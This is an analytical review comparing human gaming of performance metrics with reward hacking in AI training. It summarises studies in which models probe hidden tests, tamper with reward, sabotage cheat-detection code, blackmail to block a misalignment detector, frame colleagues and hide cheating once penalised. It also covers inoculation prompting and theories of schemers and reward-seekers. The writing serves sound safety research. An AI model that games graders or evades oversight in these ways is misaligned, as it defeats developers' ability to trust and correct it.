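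The best evidence on whether noticing a grader leads Anthropic's models to obey it comes from Claude Fable 5. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader while it worked, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is a causal test, like the contrastive-belief method, but the effects were less worrying than o3's broken promises. Anthropic describes them as mostly superficial, since the model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. It didn't become noticeably more misaligned, and its representation of the grader was less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

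At least one newer OpenAI model has tried harder to learn about its grader. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR also detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

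## Models trained where cheating pays

Most of the cheating described so far happened on the task that rewarded it. Jacob and Levitt showed that some Chicago teachers had altered answer sheets, but could not show whether those teachers became less honest about anything else. Graham's claim that school leaves people looking for tricks is about this kind of spread from one task to others. Researchers can study spread more directly in an AI model by training it on tasks that reward cheating and then testing it on unrelated ones.

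Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early study of this kind. A model trained on milder forms of gaming, such as flattery, tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials.

### Anthropic's coding experiment

The best-known result comes from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme where it could score well without solving the problem.

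The model might not have found the cheats unaided. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, mention that Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to discover them. MacDiarmid's team therefore gave the model this knowledge, either by describing the cheats in its instructions or by first training it on invented documents that discussed them. Højmark and colleagues later used documents in a similar way to change what o3 believed about its grader.

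The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, though nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people with malicious purposes and reasoned about harmful goals. When the team asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

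Two of the tests, in versions that other teams later adapted, show what the researchers were looking for. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, it works as a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager gets caught breaking the rules, and it can frame someone. The scenarios are staged, and another AI model usually judges the answers, so the rates don't measure how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

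Anthropic then gave the model the usual safety training, which rewards answers that people rate highly. This eliminated misconduct in tests that resembled a chat. But in some tests that gave the model a task to carry out, up to 70 percent of the misconduct remained, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 such tasks might still have done so in 14. A developer who only tested conversations would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

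### Mixed results elsewhere

Other teams have tried to reproduce this with models that anyone can download. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes one attempt at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but their misconduct elsewhere was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, and a second run of the same training produced a model that did so in 39 percent. Neither model's rate of misconduct exceeded 10 percent on any other test the team lists.

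*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result from training Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to, so coding practice alone doesn't seem to have caused the rise.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks and let the models discover ways to cheat on their own. Both came to cheat often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about the same as before on MacDiarmid's six tests of broader misconduct. The researchers also tried to provoke such misconduct by telling a model that cheating was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable" while still rewarding it for cheating. The model kept cheating but showed no sign of misbehaving more broadly.

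The difference may arise because a model that reads about the cheats beforehand learns cheating as a single trait with bad associations, while a model that discovers many separate tricks learns them as separate skills. Yudelson and Ivanov also suspect that their training may have been too weak. A commenter on their post says that several private attempts to produce this kind of spread failed and were never written up. If that's right, the published results make it look more common than it is.

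### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid's team had the most reliable success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers add a line to the model's instructions during training and leave it out afterwards. One version that Jose and Stastny used says, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

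The model still learns to cheat, but in Anthropic's experiment the inoculation reduced misconduct elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, though they tried each wording in only one run.

MacDiarmid's team proposed an explanation. Pretraining text links cheating with dishonesty and ill will, so rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen those traits too. If the instructions allow the cheat, cheating becomes a way of following instructions, and the link is broken. The model could then get better at cheating without becoming more dishonest or malicious.

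In *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the two papers that introduced the technique, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it to stop a model from learning the bad behaviour at all. They trained models to imitate example answers, with no reward involved. In one case, every example was a cheating solution to a coding problem, and they added an instruction asking for a cheating solution. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model cheated less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. Irrelevant instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

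In most of their tests, the instructions that best provoked the bad behaviour before training also gave the best protection. This makes sense if training only changes what the instructions haven't already accounted for. But the method can be fragile. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, says researchers still poorly understand why inoculation works.

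In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model's answers favored cheating, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so its answers about cheating were a poor guide to its later behavior. If a good opinion of cheating were enough to prevent the spread, the training should have worked at least as well as a line in the instructions. The researchers suspect that the documents instead strengthened the old link between cheating and misconduct.

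### When the misconduct comes back

Dubiński and colleagues looked for gaps in this protection. They trained models on small sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or false answers to trivia questions, along with an inoculating instruction that excused the bad behavior. On ordinary questions, the models behaved much better than they would have without the instruction. But they often misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment.

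An instruction that only slightly resembled the one used in training could still bring out the trained behavior. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no instruction, most of these inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the original instruction, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words. The results varied a lot between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much smaller gap.

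Other remedies had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20 percent insecure code examples and 80 percent harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as code. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad is unlikely to guess which prompts to test.

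These experiments used imitation, whereas Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński's team tested these two features separately, and each narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the exact inoculation prompt 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's false trivia answers, and 11.6 percent after training on its own. Including the reasoning reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. The gap may therefore be smaller in Anthropic's models, but the team did not test full reinforcement learning.

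Later work has begun to explain which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the strongest triggers produce internal activity most like that produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a version that marks the bad examples with an invented word. The word often triggered misconduct even when the sentence negated the word.

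### Cheating learned from honest answers

A model can also learn to cheat from training that never reinforces a cheat. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one mistaken test, so that only a cheat could pass them all. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28 percent of its answers.
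2. They kept only honest answers, 146 in all, and checked many of them by hand.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on those honest answers, including the reasoning that led to them.

The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. It cheated less when the researchers kept the instruction during training.

The most likely explanation is that training strengthened the reasoning in the honest answers along with the code. In half of those answers, the model mentioned the tests while working towards a solution, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass them. The procedure is almost the reverse of inoculation, since it removes an instruction that would have explained why the model was thinking about the tests.

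The effect depended on how much a model already cheated. Training on the same answers made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. The experiment also trained models only by imitation and in a single coding setting, and the researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. It does show that a perfectly accurate grader might not be enough if it checks only the answer. That could be relevant to o3, which reasoned about its graders more as training went on, even though very little cheating succeeded during that run.

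### Seeking reward, or being a cheat

MacDiarmid's results have at least two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to seek reward by doing whatever it expects to score well. Or it may have taught the model to see itself as the kind of agent that cheats, and so to act like one even when there is no reward to gain.

Inoculation is the best evidence for the second reading. An inoculated model also gets rewarded for cheating, so if the reward alone caused the spread, permission to cheat shouldn't have made much difference. It is also hard to see why a model would expect framing a colleague to raise its score, though it might guess that the test rewards a dramatic response.

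The o3 checkpoints seem closer to the first reading. They followed the grader more as training went on, but OpenAI ran two of MacDiarmid's tests on the model and found no misaligned behaviour, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudelson and Ivanov's post. Two tests can't rule out a bad character, but they suggest that a model can come to follow its grader much more without developing a bad character.

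Yudelson and Ivanov favour a third reading for their own models, in which training produced a set of separate tricks. A model that wanted reward in general should have searched hard for loopholes everywhere, but theirs often tried one trick on an unfamiliar task and gave up. But a set of tricks wouldn't explain why the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b model in Højmark's experiments also followed the grader's preferences in coding style. Following a preference the model already knows about may be easier than searching a new environment for a weakness.

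The contrastive-belief method could also help here. If a model that frames colleagues stopped doing so once it believed graders punish it, the model was probably seeking reward, or approval for some further end. If it continued, that would suggest the behavior comes from its character or habits.

### Bankers and coin tosses

A well-known experiment on people also concerns identity. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Before the tosses, some employees answered questions about their work at the bank and the others about everyday life.

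The second group reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, close to the 50 percent we would expect from honest people. Those who had just been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2 percent, as we would expect if they had misreported about one losing toss in six as a win. Employees in other industries didn't become less honest when reminded of their jobs. The bankers look a little like a conditionally misaligned model, in that they were honest unless reminded of the setting where they had learned to behave differently.

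In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that they had tried to reproduce the result with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. Norms may differ between banks and between countries. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that the banks willing to take part might not have been typical. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own study, which used a single bank.

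Even if the original result is right, it doesn't show that gaming a metric at work makes people dishonest elsewhere. The experiment tested a brief reminder and didn't compare bankers who had gamed their targets with bankers who hadn't. Hanna and Wang found that nurses who cheated at dice were more often fraudulently absent, but this doesn't show it either, because those nurses may have been less honest all along. A proper test would randomly assign people to jobs with and without easily gamed targets, and measure their honesty outside work before and after.

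## Conditions that turn effort toward the evaluator

Gaming and evaluator orientation can have different causes. A laboratory can publish hundreds of false findings just because its methods are fast, even if no one there is thinking about hiring committees. By contrast, a Chinese graduate could court her evaluator only if she knew who he was. The table compares the earlier cases on seven conditions that might turn effort away from the work and toward whoever judges it. The evidence can't be rated precisely, so "strong" means that a good experiment or several kinds of record point the same way, and "weak" means that the evidence is mostly anecdotes.

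| Condition | Human evidence | Counterpart in training | AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the work goes unjudged | Strong that effort often shifts: Kentucky, Kenya, English eye clinics | Qualities of an answer that the grader doesn't score | None that varies this alone |
| People can learn what the evaluator wants | Strong: randomised trial of Chinese officials | What a model knows or infers about its grader | Direct: copies of o3 with opposite beliefs |
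| Score and purpose diverge | Moderate: Kenyan and Indian trials, which also differed in other ways | Faulty tests and mistaken graders | Several, with mixed results on wider misconduct |
| One skill at reading evaluators pays on many tasks | Weak: observations of students and founders | Many training tasks with similar graders | None, only a mathematical model |
| High stakes or a cut-off | Strong for cut-offs, moderate for stakes: ambulance records, Chicago answer sheets | Large differences in reward, pass-or-fail tests | None that varies this alone |
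| No independent measure | Strong that such a measure exposes gaming, weak that it prevents it | A test kept out of training | Partial: misconduct survived in tests unlike the safety training |
| Prior disposition | Strong that people differ, weak on why: call-centre audits | Habits from pretraining and earlier training | Partial: permission to cheat changes what else a model learns |

Wells Fargo had nearly all of these conditions at once, so it is a poor guide to which mattered most. Safelite is more informative because its strong incentives did little harm where careless work cost the installer money.

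### Work that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI by treating the AI model as the worker and the grader as the pay scheme. An answer has several qualities, such as correctness and readability, and the grader scores only some of them. The model has limited effort to divide, and gives each quality a weight:

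Scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

Unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's value to the developer, and r is the reward the grader gives for it. λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the model's behavior follows the grader instead of the developer's purpose.

Suppose correctness and readability are each worth 1, and the grader gives 1 for correctness and 0 for readability. If λ is 0.5, their weights are 1 and 0.5. If the benefit of effort grows with its square root, the model puts 80 percent of its effort into correctness. The developer would prefer an even split, which the total value falls short of by about 5 percent. The loss is about 23 percent if λ is 0.9 and about 0.1 percent if λ is 0.1.

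Wang and Huang prove that some neglect is inevitable under their assumptions, but the example shows that it can be tiny. They say researchers could estimate λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments. Their "as if" account doesn't establish motive, because a model that seeks reward and one that follows a collection of habits could have the same λ. Neglect also isn't always gaming, since a model that writes correct but unreadable code may have put its effort elsewhere.

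They also argue that the problem gets worse as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, T tools give at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. Developers who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100.

Coverage does fall in this example, but Wang and Huang conclude that hacking therefore grows "without bound", which they haven't proved. In their own formula, if the grader scores nothing, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the model divides its effort exactly as the developer would like. Take 100 equally valuable qualities and a λ of 0.5:

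- If the grader pays 1 for each of 50 qualities, the loss is about 5 percent.
- If it pays 1 for a single quality, the loss is only about 0.5 percent.
- If it pays 50 for that single quality, the loss is about 71 percent.

How strongly the grader rewards what it scores therefore matters as much as how much it leaves out. One overall score can depend on many qualities, as a total exam mark depends on every question, contrary to Wang and Huang's further claim that a grader giving such a score covers only one quality.

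Their method also requires the developer to know what each quality is worth. *Holding accountability to account* describes a student who interviewed Milwaukee officials in 1935 about whether to spend spare money for parks on supervising play or on maintenance. The officials couldn't agree because they weighted the goals of the parks differently. A developer's staff might disagree in the same way about how much readability is worth.

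There is strong evidence that people often shift effort toward scored work, but unscored work doesn't always get worse. In the Indian trial, pupils also improved in subjects that earned no bonuses. Wang and Huang's theory allows for this because effort on a scored quality can improve a related one. They suggest testing the theory by giving the same AI model more tools and measuring the unscored qualities.

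### Ways to score without serving the purpose

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi offered one cent for every rat tail. Residents delivered thousands, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had started breeding rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues call this "proxy failure" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), meaning that a metric drifts away from the goal it stands for. They argue that pressure toward proxy failure arises when the metric both has consequences for the people or things being judged and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal equally well.

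They expect complex systems to offer more of these ways, but say this still needs rigorous testing. The Kenyan and Indian school trials suggest that complexity isn't the whole explanation. Teaching is presumably about as complex in both countries, and test design seems to have mattered more.

The theory is hard to refute because John and colleagues say that various constraints can stop the pressure from having any effect, so even a metric that nobody games fits the theory. A more testable claim is that competition among those who set the metrics limits the problem. Competition can evidently be slow to do so, since Wells Fargo competed with other banks throughout the 14 years of its sales scandal.

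Proxy failure is often only partial, as John and colleagues stress. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* quotes Nicholas Timmins's judgment that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" under targets. LSE was promoting its own research, but the patient surveys also indicate that waits fell.

The counterpart in AI training is a faulty test, and experiments disagree about whether learning to exploit one leads to wider misconduct.

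### Stakes and cut-offs

John and colleagues cite many writers who think higher stakes increase the pressure on a metric. The Chicago cheating data fit this view. The evidence on the effect of cut-offs is stronger, because it includes ambulance response times that were altered to fall just under eight minutes.

For a model in training, the closest equivalent to high stakes, such as the risk of losing a job, is a large difference in reward between attempts. According to Redwood Research, some common training methods usually stop a single update from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 percent, so beyond some point a higher reward has no further effect.

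Cut-offs have a close counterpart in AI training, where a grader may reward a program only if it passes every test. If a program already passes nine of ten tests, adding a special case for the last one earns the whole reward. If the grader rewarded each test equally, the same trick would earn only a tenth of it. An experiment could compare these two graders on the same tasks.

### When reading the evaluator pays on every task

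The condition with the best evidence, for both people and models, is whether they can learn what the evaluator wants, because the Chinese trial and the experiments by Højmark and colleagues varied it deliberately.

Neither experiment shows when someone will learn to look for this information unprompted. Looking for it should help most when the same skill works on many tasks. A student with ten exams can use old papers to predict the questions in all ten, while knowledge of contract law helps with only one or two. The human evidence that variety encourages this habit is weak, since neither the Edinburgh study nor Graham's account of founders compared people who faced few evaluators with people who faced many.

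A mathematical toy model from 2026 explores how this might work in AI training. It treats every attempt at a task as either reasoning about reward or not. The expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·l

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, r is its average score when it does, and l is its average score when it relies on ordinary task skill.

Suppose p is 0.01, r is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Reasoning about reward works better, but the model rarely does it. The toy model assumes that p and l each depend on an underlying number through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps them between 0 and 1. Training pushes each number up in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise expected reward. If both are equally easy to learn, the initial pushes are:

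- on reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(r − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198
- on task skill: (1 − p)l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2376

The push on task skill is 120 times as large as the push on reward-seeking. Because reward-seeking rarely succeeds during training, the model mostly gets better at the task.

Suppose the model trains on many similar tasks. If reward-seeking carries over completely between tasks and task skill doesn't carry over at all, every task adds to the same push toward reward-seeking. With 120 tasks, that push equals the push toward skill at any one task.

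This arithmetic is illustrative. An equal push doesn't mean that reward-seeking wins, because task skill needs to improve much less. If r stays at 0.6, task skill catches up while the model still reasons about reward in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, and reward-seeking then loses its advantage. But if the model also gets better at reasoning about reward, and that improvement carries over too, reward-seeking can keep its advantage and take over.

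The example depends heavily on the assumption that skill at one task doesn't carry over to others. Arithmetic, for instance, helps with many tasks without being reward-seeking. If 1 percent of the push on task skill carried over to each other task, the initial pushes in this example would never be equal, however many tasks there were.

Simulations with less uniform tasks showed the same general pattern, with reward-seeking becoming more common as training became more varied. It took more variety when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. But the simulations assumed that reward-seeking improved scores on average and carried over to other tasks at least as well as task skill did. The growth of grader-following in o3 is consistent with the toy model but doesn't test it, because the researchers studied a single training run. A better test would be to train copies of a small model on different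 numbers of tasks and measure how well reward-seeking and task skill each carried over.

### This mark, this act or this job

A model that learns to seek selection could still want different things. In his Redwood Research essay, Mallen distinguishes several kinds, three of which have fairly close human counterparts:

- **A reward-on-the-episode seeker** wants a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one score. It resembles the oceanography student who wanted to pass this one exam.
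- **A return-on-the-action seeker** wants credit for a single action. It resembles a telemarketer who reports a false pledge for the money on that call, whatever this does to the campaign.
- **A deployment influence-seeker** wants to be the model that developers put to work, even if this means giving up reward. It resembles an official who would turn down a bonus to keep her post.

An action's return is the reward that follows it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

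Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end, in which case, according to Mallen, the first two kinds behave the same. They can differ if developers score steps separately, since a return-on-the-action seeker might then seek credit for one step even if this lowered the total.

Mallen suggests an "honest test" to help tell the kinds apart. Developers offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated system and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should give itself the maximum score, even if developers will then refuse to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model trained to refuse such offers might learn not to believe them.

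The distinction also matters when developers use one copy of a model to check another. A reward-on-the-episode seeker gains nothing by protecting the other copy, so it should report misconduct as long as it expects a reward for doing so. An influence-seeker might keep quiet if it expected a report to lead developers to withdraw both copies.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests; sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own ends. All three might do well in any interview an eight-year-old could devise.

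Cotra's types only partly match Bevan and Hood's, although both include a "saint". Cotra's saint has the right goals, while Bevan and Hood's saint may not share all of those goals but reports its own failures. The rational maniac is Bevan and Hood's closest match to Cotra's schemer.

Bevan and Hood's list also leaves out the sycophant, who wants approval for its own sake, and Cotra's leaves out the reactive gamer, who shares the evaluator's goals but games anyway. Many of the people in these cases may have been reactive gamers, including the Atlanta teacher who said he was trying to save his school. A model could similarly prefer to write correct code but still cheat on a test it couldn't pass.

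Both lists sort people or models by their aims, so neither has a category for behavior that comes from a mix of habits. Cotra reports that some optimists think her categories treat models too much like people, and expect models to act more like tools or largely out of habit.

The telemarketers' different responses suggest that people's prior dispositions matter a great deal, but measurement may itself change those dispositions. Frey and Osterloh (2006) argue in *Evaluations* that evaluating researchers makes them develop counter-strategies and weakens their interest in the work.

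For a model, the counterpart is what it brings from pretraining and earlier training. In the toy model, this includes the starting value of p. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the initial push on task skill would be about 1,200 times the push on reward-seeking. Jose and Stastny's experiment comes closest to testing disposition. They first taught a model to speak well of cheating, and this gave no protection.

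### Hiding the grader

Hiding which supervisor would judge the Chinese graduates seems to have improved their work. Developers could try something similar by using many different graders, or by having experts judge what a model tells people who know less. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* says that uncertainty about the grader might often make a capable model less manipulative, but that the model would keep looking for clues. The model could guess a grader's politics and knowledge from the task, and it could still use flattery, which works on most people.

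Even a model that always acted as if the best experts its developers could find were judging it could mislead those experts about things they couldn't check. If the medieval Church had trained a model with its best scholars as graders, the model would have learned to satisfy them, even where they were wrong.

The Chinese graduates could not tell who would judge them, because the draw came only after they had finished their work. Developers could copy this by choosing the grader at random after the model has answered. The model could still learn what all the graders have in common, but it could not tell from the task which of them would judge it.

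Developers could also set traps that look like opportunities to cheat, and penalise a model for taking them. Suppose 10 of every 100 such opportunities are traps. A model that can't tell which are traps has a 10 percent risk of being penalised each time it cheats. If it learns to recognise nine of the traps, only one remains among the other 91 opportunities, and its risk falls to about 1 percent. A model could also be fairly sure that an opportunity was real if it depended on a discovery no human knew about, because nobody could have staged it.

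### Penalising visible gaming

Penalties have a similar weakness if developers can see only some of the gaming. Suppose a model cheats openly in ten of 100 tasks and subtly in another ten, and developers penalise the open cheats. The model might stop cheating openly, leaving only the ten subtle cheats, or it might replace the open cheats with subtle ones and still cheat in 20 tasks. Developers would see no cheating either way.

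Cotra says it is unclear whether penalties applied after the fact would make a sycophantic model well-intentioned or only teach it to hide its misbehavior. The model might learn to aim for the score it will have after its developers have checked and corrected everything. These are arguments about what a capable model might do, not experimental results.

The human evidence on checks and penalties is mixed. Some Wells Fargo staff responded to the bank's checks by falsifying phone numbers, but the threat of an audit restrained some of the telemarketers. Penalties seem more likely to help when the chance of getting caught is high and people can realistically succeed through honest work.

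In a partly comparable case from AI, Anthropic's safety training removed a model's misconduct in chat-like tests but not in some others. The training might just not have carried over to those other tests, so the model may not have learned to hide anything.

Mallen worries that repeated attempts to remove visible misconduct might favour models that are better at avoiding notice. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that takes over its own scoring is likely to get caught, and its developers will train it further. An influence-seeker that leaves its scoring alone may go undetected. If training kept producing visibly misaligned models, developers would have to deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs or risk falling behind their competitors.

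An independent measure can show whether a penalty has worked only as long as it stays independent. Wells Fargo made one check much less useful by tying bonuses to it. AI developers could make the same mistake without training directly on a test, if they keep changing the training until the model passes. Kentucky had the opposite problem because its independent test had no consequences for teachers. The test revealed score inflation but gave teachers no reason to stop inflating scores.

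Developers can also remove the incentive for gaming, as Wells Fargo partly did when it eased its sales goals. A developer who finds a faulty test can repair it instead of only penalising the model for exploiting it. The repair adds no incentive to hide exploits, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

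## Where people and trained models differ

A badly designed metric affects a teacher and an AI model differently. The teacher cares about the metric because things she already wants, such as her pay, her job and her colleagues' respect, depend on it. A model's reward in training only determines how its weights change, and gives it nothing to spend or enjoy. Training may therefore change what the model aims at.

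### Reward as a cause, not a goal

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner based a well-known objection on this difference. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, and that thinking needn't have been about reward.

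For example, someone going out for pizza might be thinking that her friends will be fun and that the shop is nearby. When the first bite triggers reward in her brain, those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. The most direct way for her to become a reward optimizer would be to arrive already thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be.

Turner makes the same argument about a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is mostly processing information about rubbish at the time, so the reward strengthens that processing. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have no obvious reason to seize the button. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot care about something else.

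Turner argues that a model selected for high reward need not try to maximise it, just as people don't spend their lives trying to maximise reproductive success even though evolution selected for it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours earning reward.

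That answer is weaker when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that aims at reward then scores better than one that always writes correct code. But a model with a patchwork of habits can score just as well as the one that aims at reward. The grader's mistakes therefore make training less likely to produce the model the developers wanted, but they don't show which other kind of model it will produce.

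Turner conceded that varied training might encourage reward-seeking. Training on mazes and sonnets could strengthen thinking about reward in both tasks, while only the mazes would strengthen skill at mazes. The toy model of reward-seeking explores this possibility. Turner also said he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This matters because pretraining exposes the model to text about rewards before it receives any, so later training has some thinking about reward to strengthen. Turner has since withdrawn his argument that such thinking would arrive too late, and he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

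The o3 measurements don't test that prediction directly. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, so they count a model as reward-seeking only if it acts on beliefs about its grader. The o3 checkpoints acted on such beliefs more as training went on, but a model can do that without valuing reward for its own sake.

Højmark and colleagues' promise experiment comes closest to Turner's definition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. That looks like choosing reward over the task, though the model may have treated honesty as part of the task. Turner would also want to see a model try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with the program that calculates it. Højmark and colleagues also compared the grader with only a few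 other parties and left out OpenAI's published rules for its models, which might have influenced the model more than the grader did.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that's right, models may be moving from unconnected habits towards something more like a motive.

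Turner's argument is a reason to think selection-seeking is less likely in a robot that learns one task from scratch than the human cases might suggest. I think it doesn't settle the question for language models, which start with information about reward and train on many tasks with imperfect graders.

### Pride, friends and approval

People also bring values to work that didn't come from the metric. A teacher may take pride in teaching well, and she may have friends who would think less of her for cheating and a family that doesn't care about test scores. These values and ties often restrain gaming, but they can also encourage it, as when staff at an ambulance trust altered records partly out of loyalty to it.

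Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, traces much of this to a built-in reward for approval. He thinks the brain rewards us when someone whose attention we have seems pleased, and penalises us when they seem unhappy. The same happens with people we only imagine, so we can feel proud or ashamed when we are alone. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day. On his account, the same reward makes people seek status, avoid blame and take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

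Unlike a grader, imagined friends know whatever we know. A clerk who changes an ambulance's response time from 8:10 to 7:59 may fool her employer, but her imagined friends know both numbers. A grader that sees only the final record rewards the altered time as much as a real 7:59. Byrnes argues that if a trainer secretly rewarded a robot whenever he noticed it following rules, the robot would learn to want him to notice, and wouldn't come to take pride in the rules.

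His theory relies on a brain circuit that he has hypothesised but not established. Even if he is right, a lot depends on whose approval a person has in mind. A Wells Fargo banker could have imagined a disappointed customer or a manager who praised the highest seller.

A pretrained model might have a substitute for these ties, because it has learned from the writing of people who care what others think. It can imitate either a conscientious programmer or a cynical one. Byrnes agrees that language models show some of the behaviour he attributes to approval, but other researchers argue that this behaviour is brittle and will break down as models become more capable. He doesn't take a side, because he expects the most powerful AI to come from a different design. He says an AI built mainly by reinforcement learning would have no reward for approval unless its programmers added one, which they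 don't yet know how to do.

The o3 checkpoints give some reason to doubt that a conscience learned from text will survive capabilities training. Both checkpoints had the same pretraining, including whatever it taught them about keeping promises, but the late one's honesty depended far more on the grader. Safety training might have preserved more of that conscience. On balance, the lack of a built-in reward for approval seems to make selection-seeking more likely in models, though we don't know how much of the human restraint in their pretraining text carries over.

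### A yearly test or a million scores

A Kentucky teacher faced the state test once a year, and on most working days nobody scored her. A model forms habits during pretraining, before anyone scores it on completing tasks, but once reinforcement learning begins, its attempts change it only through the scores they receive.

Training makes many more attempts than a person does, so it is more likely to find a way to cheat. Suppose either would find a certain trick in one attempt out of 100,000. Someone who makes 200 attempts a year has about a 0.2 percent chance of finding it in any year. A training run with a million attempts would find it ten times on average, and could reinforce it each time.

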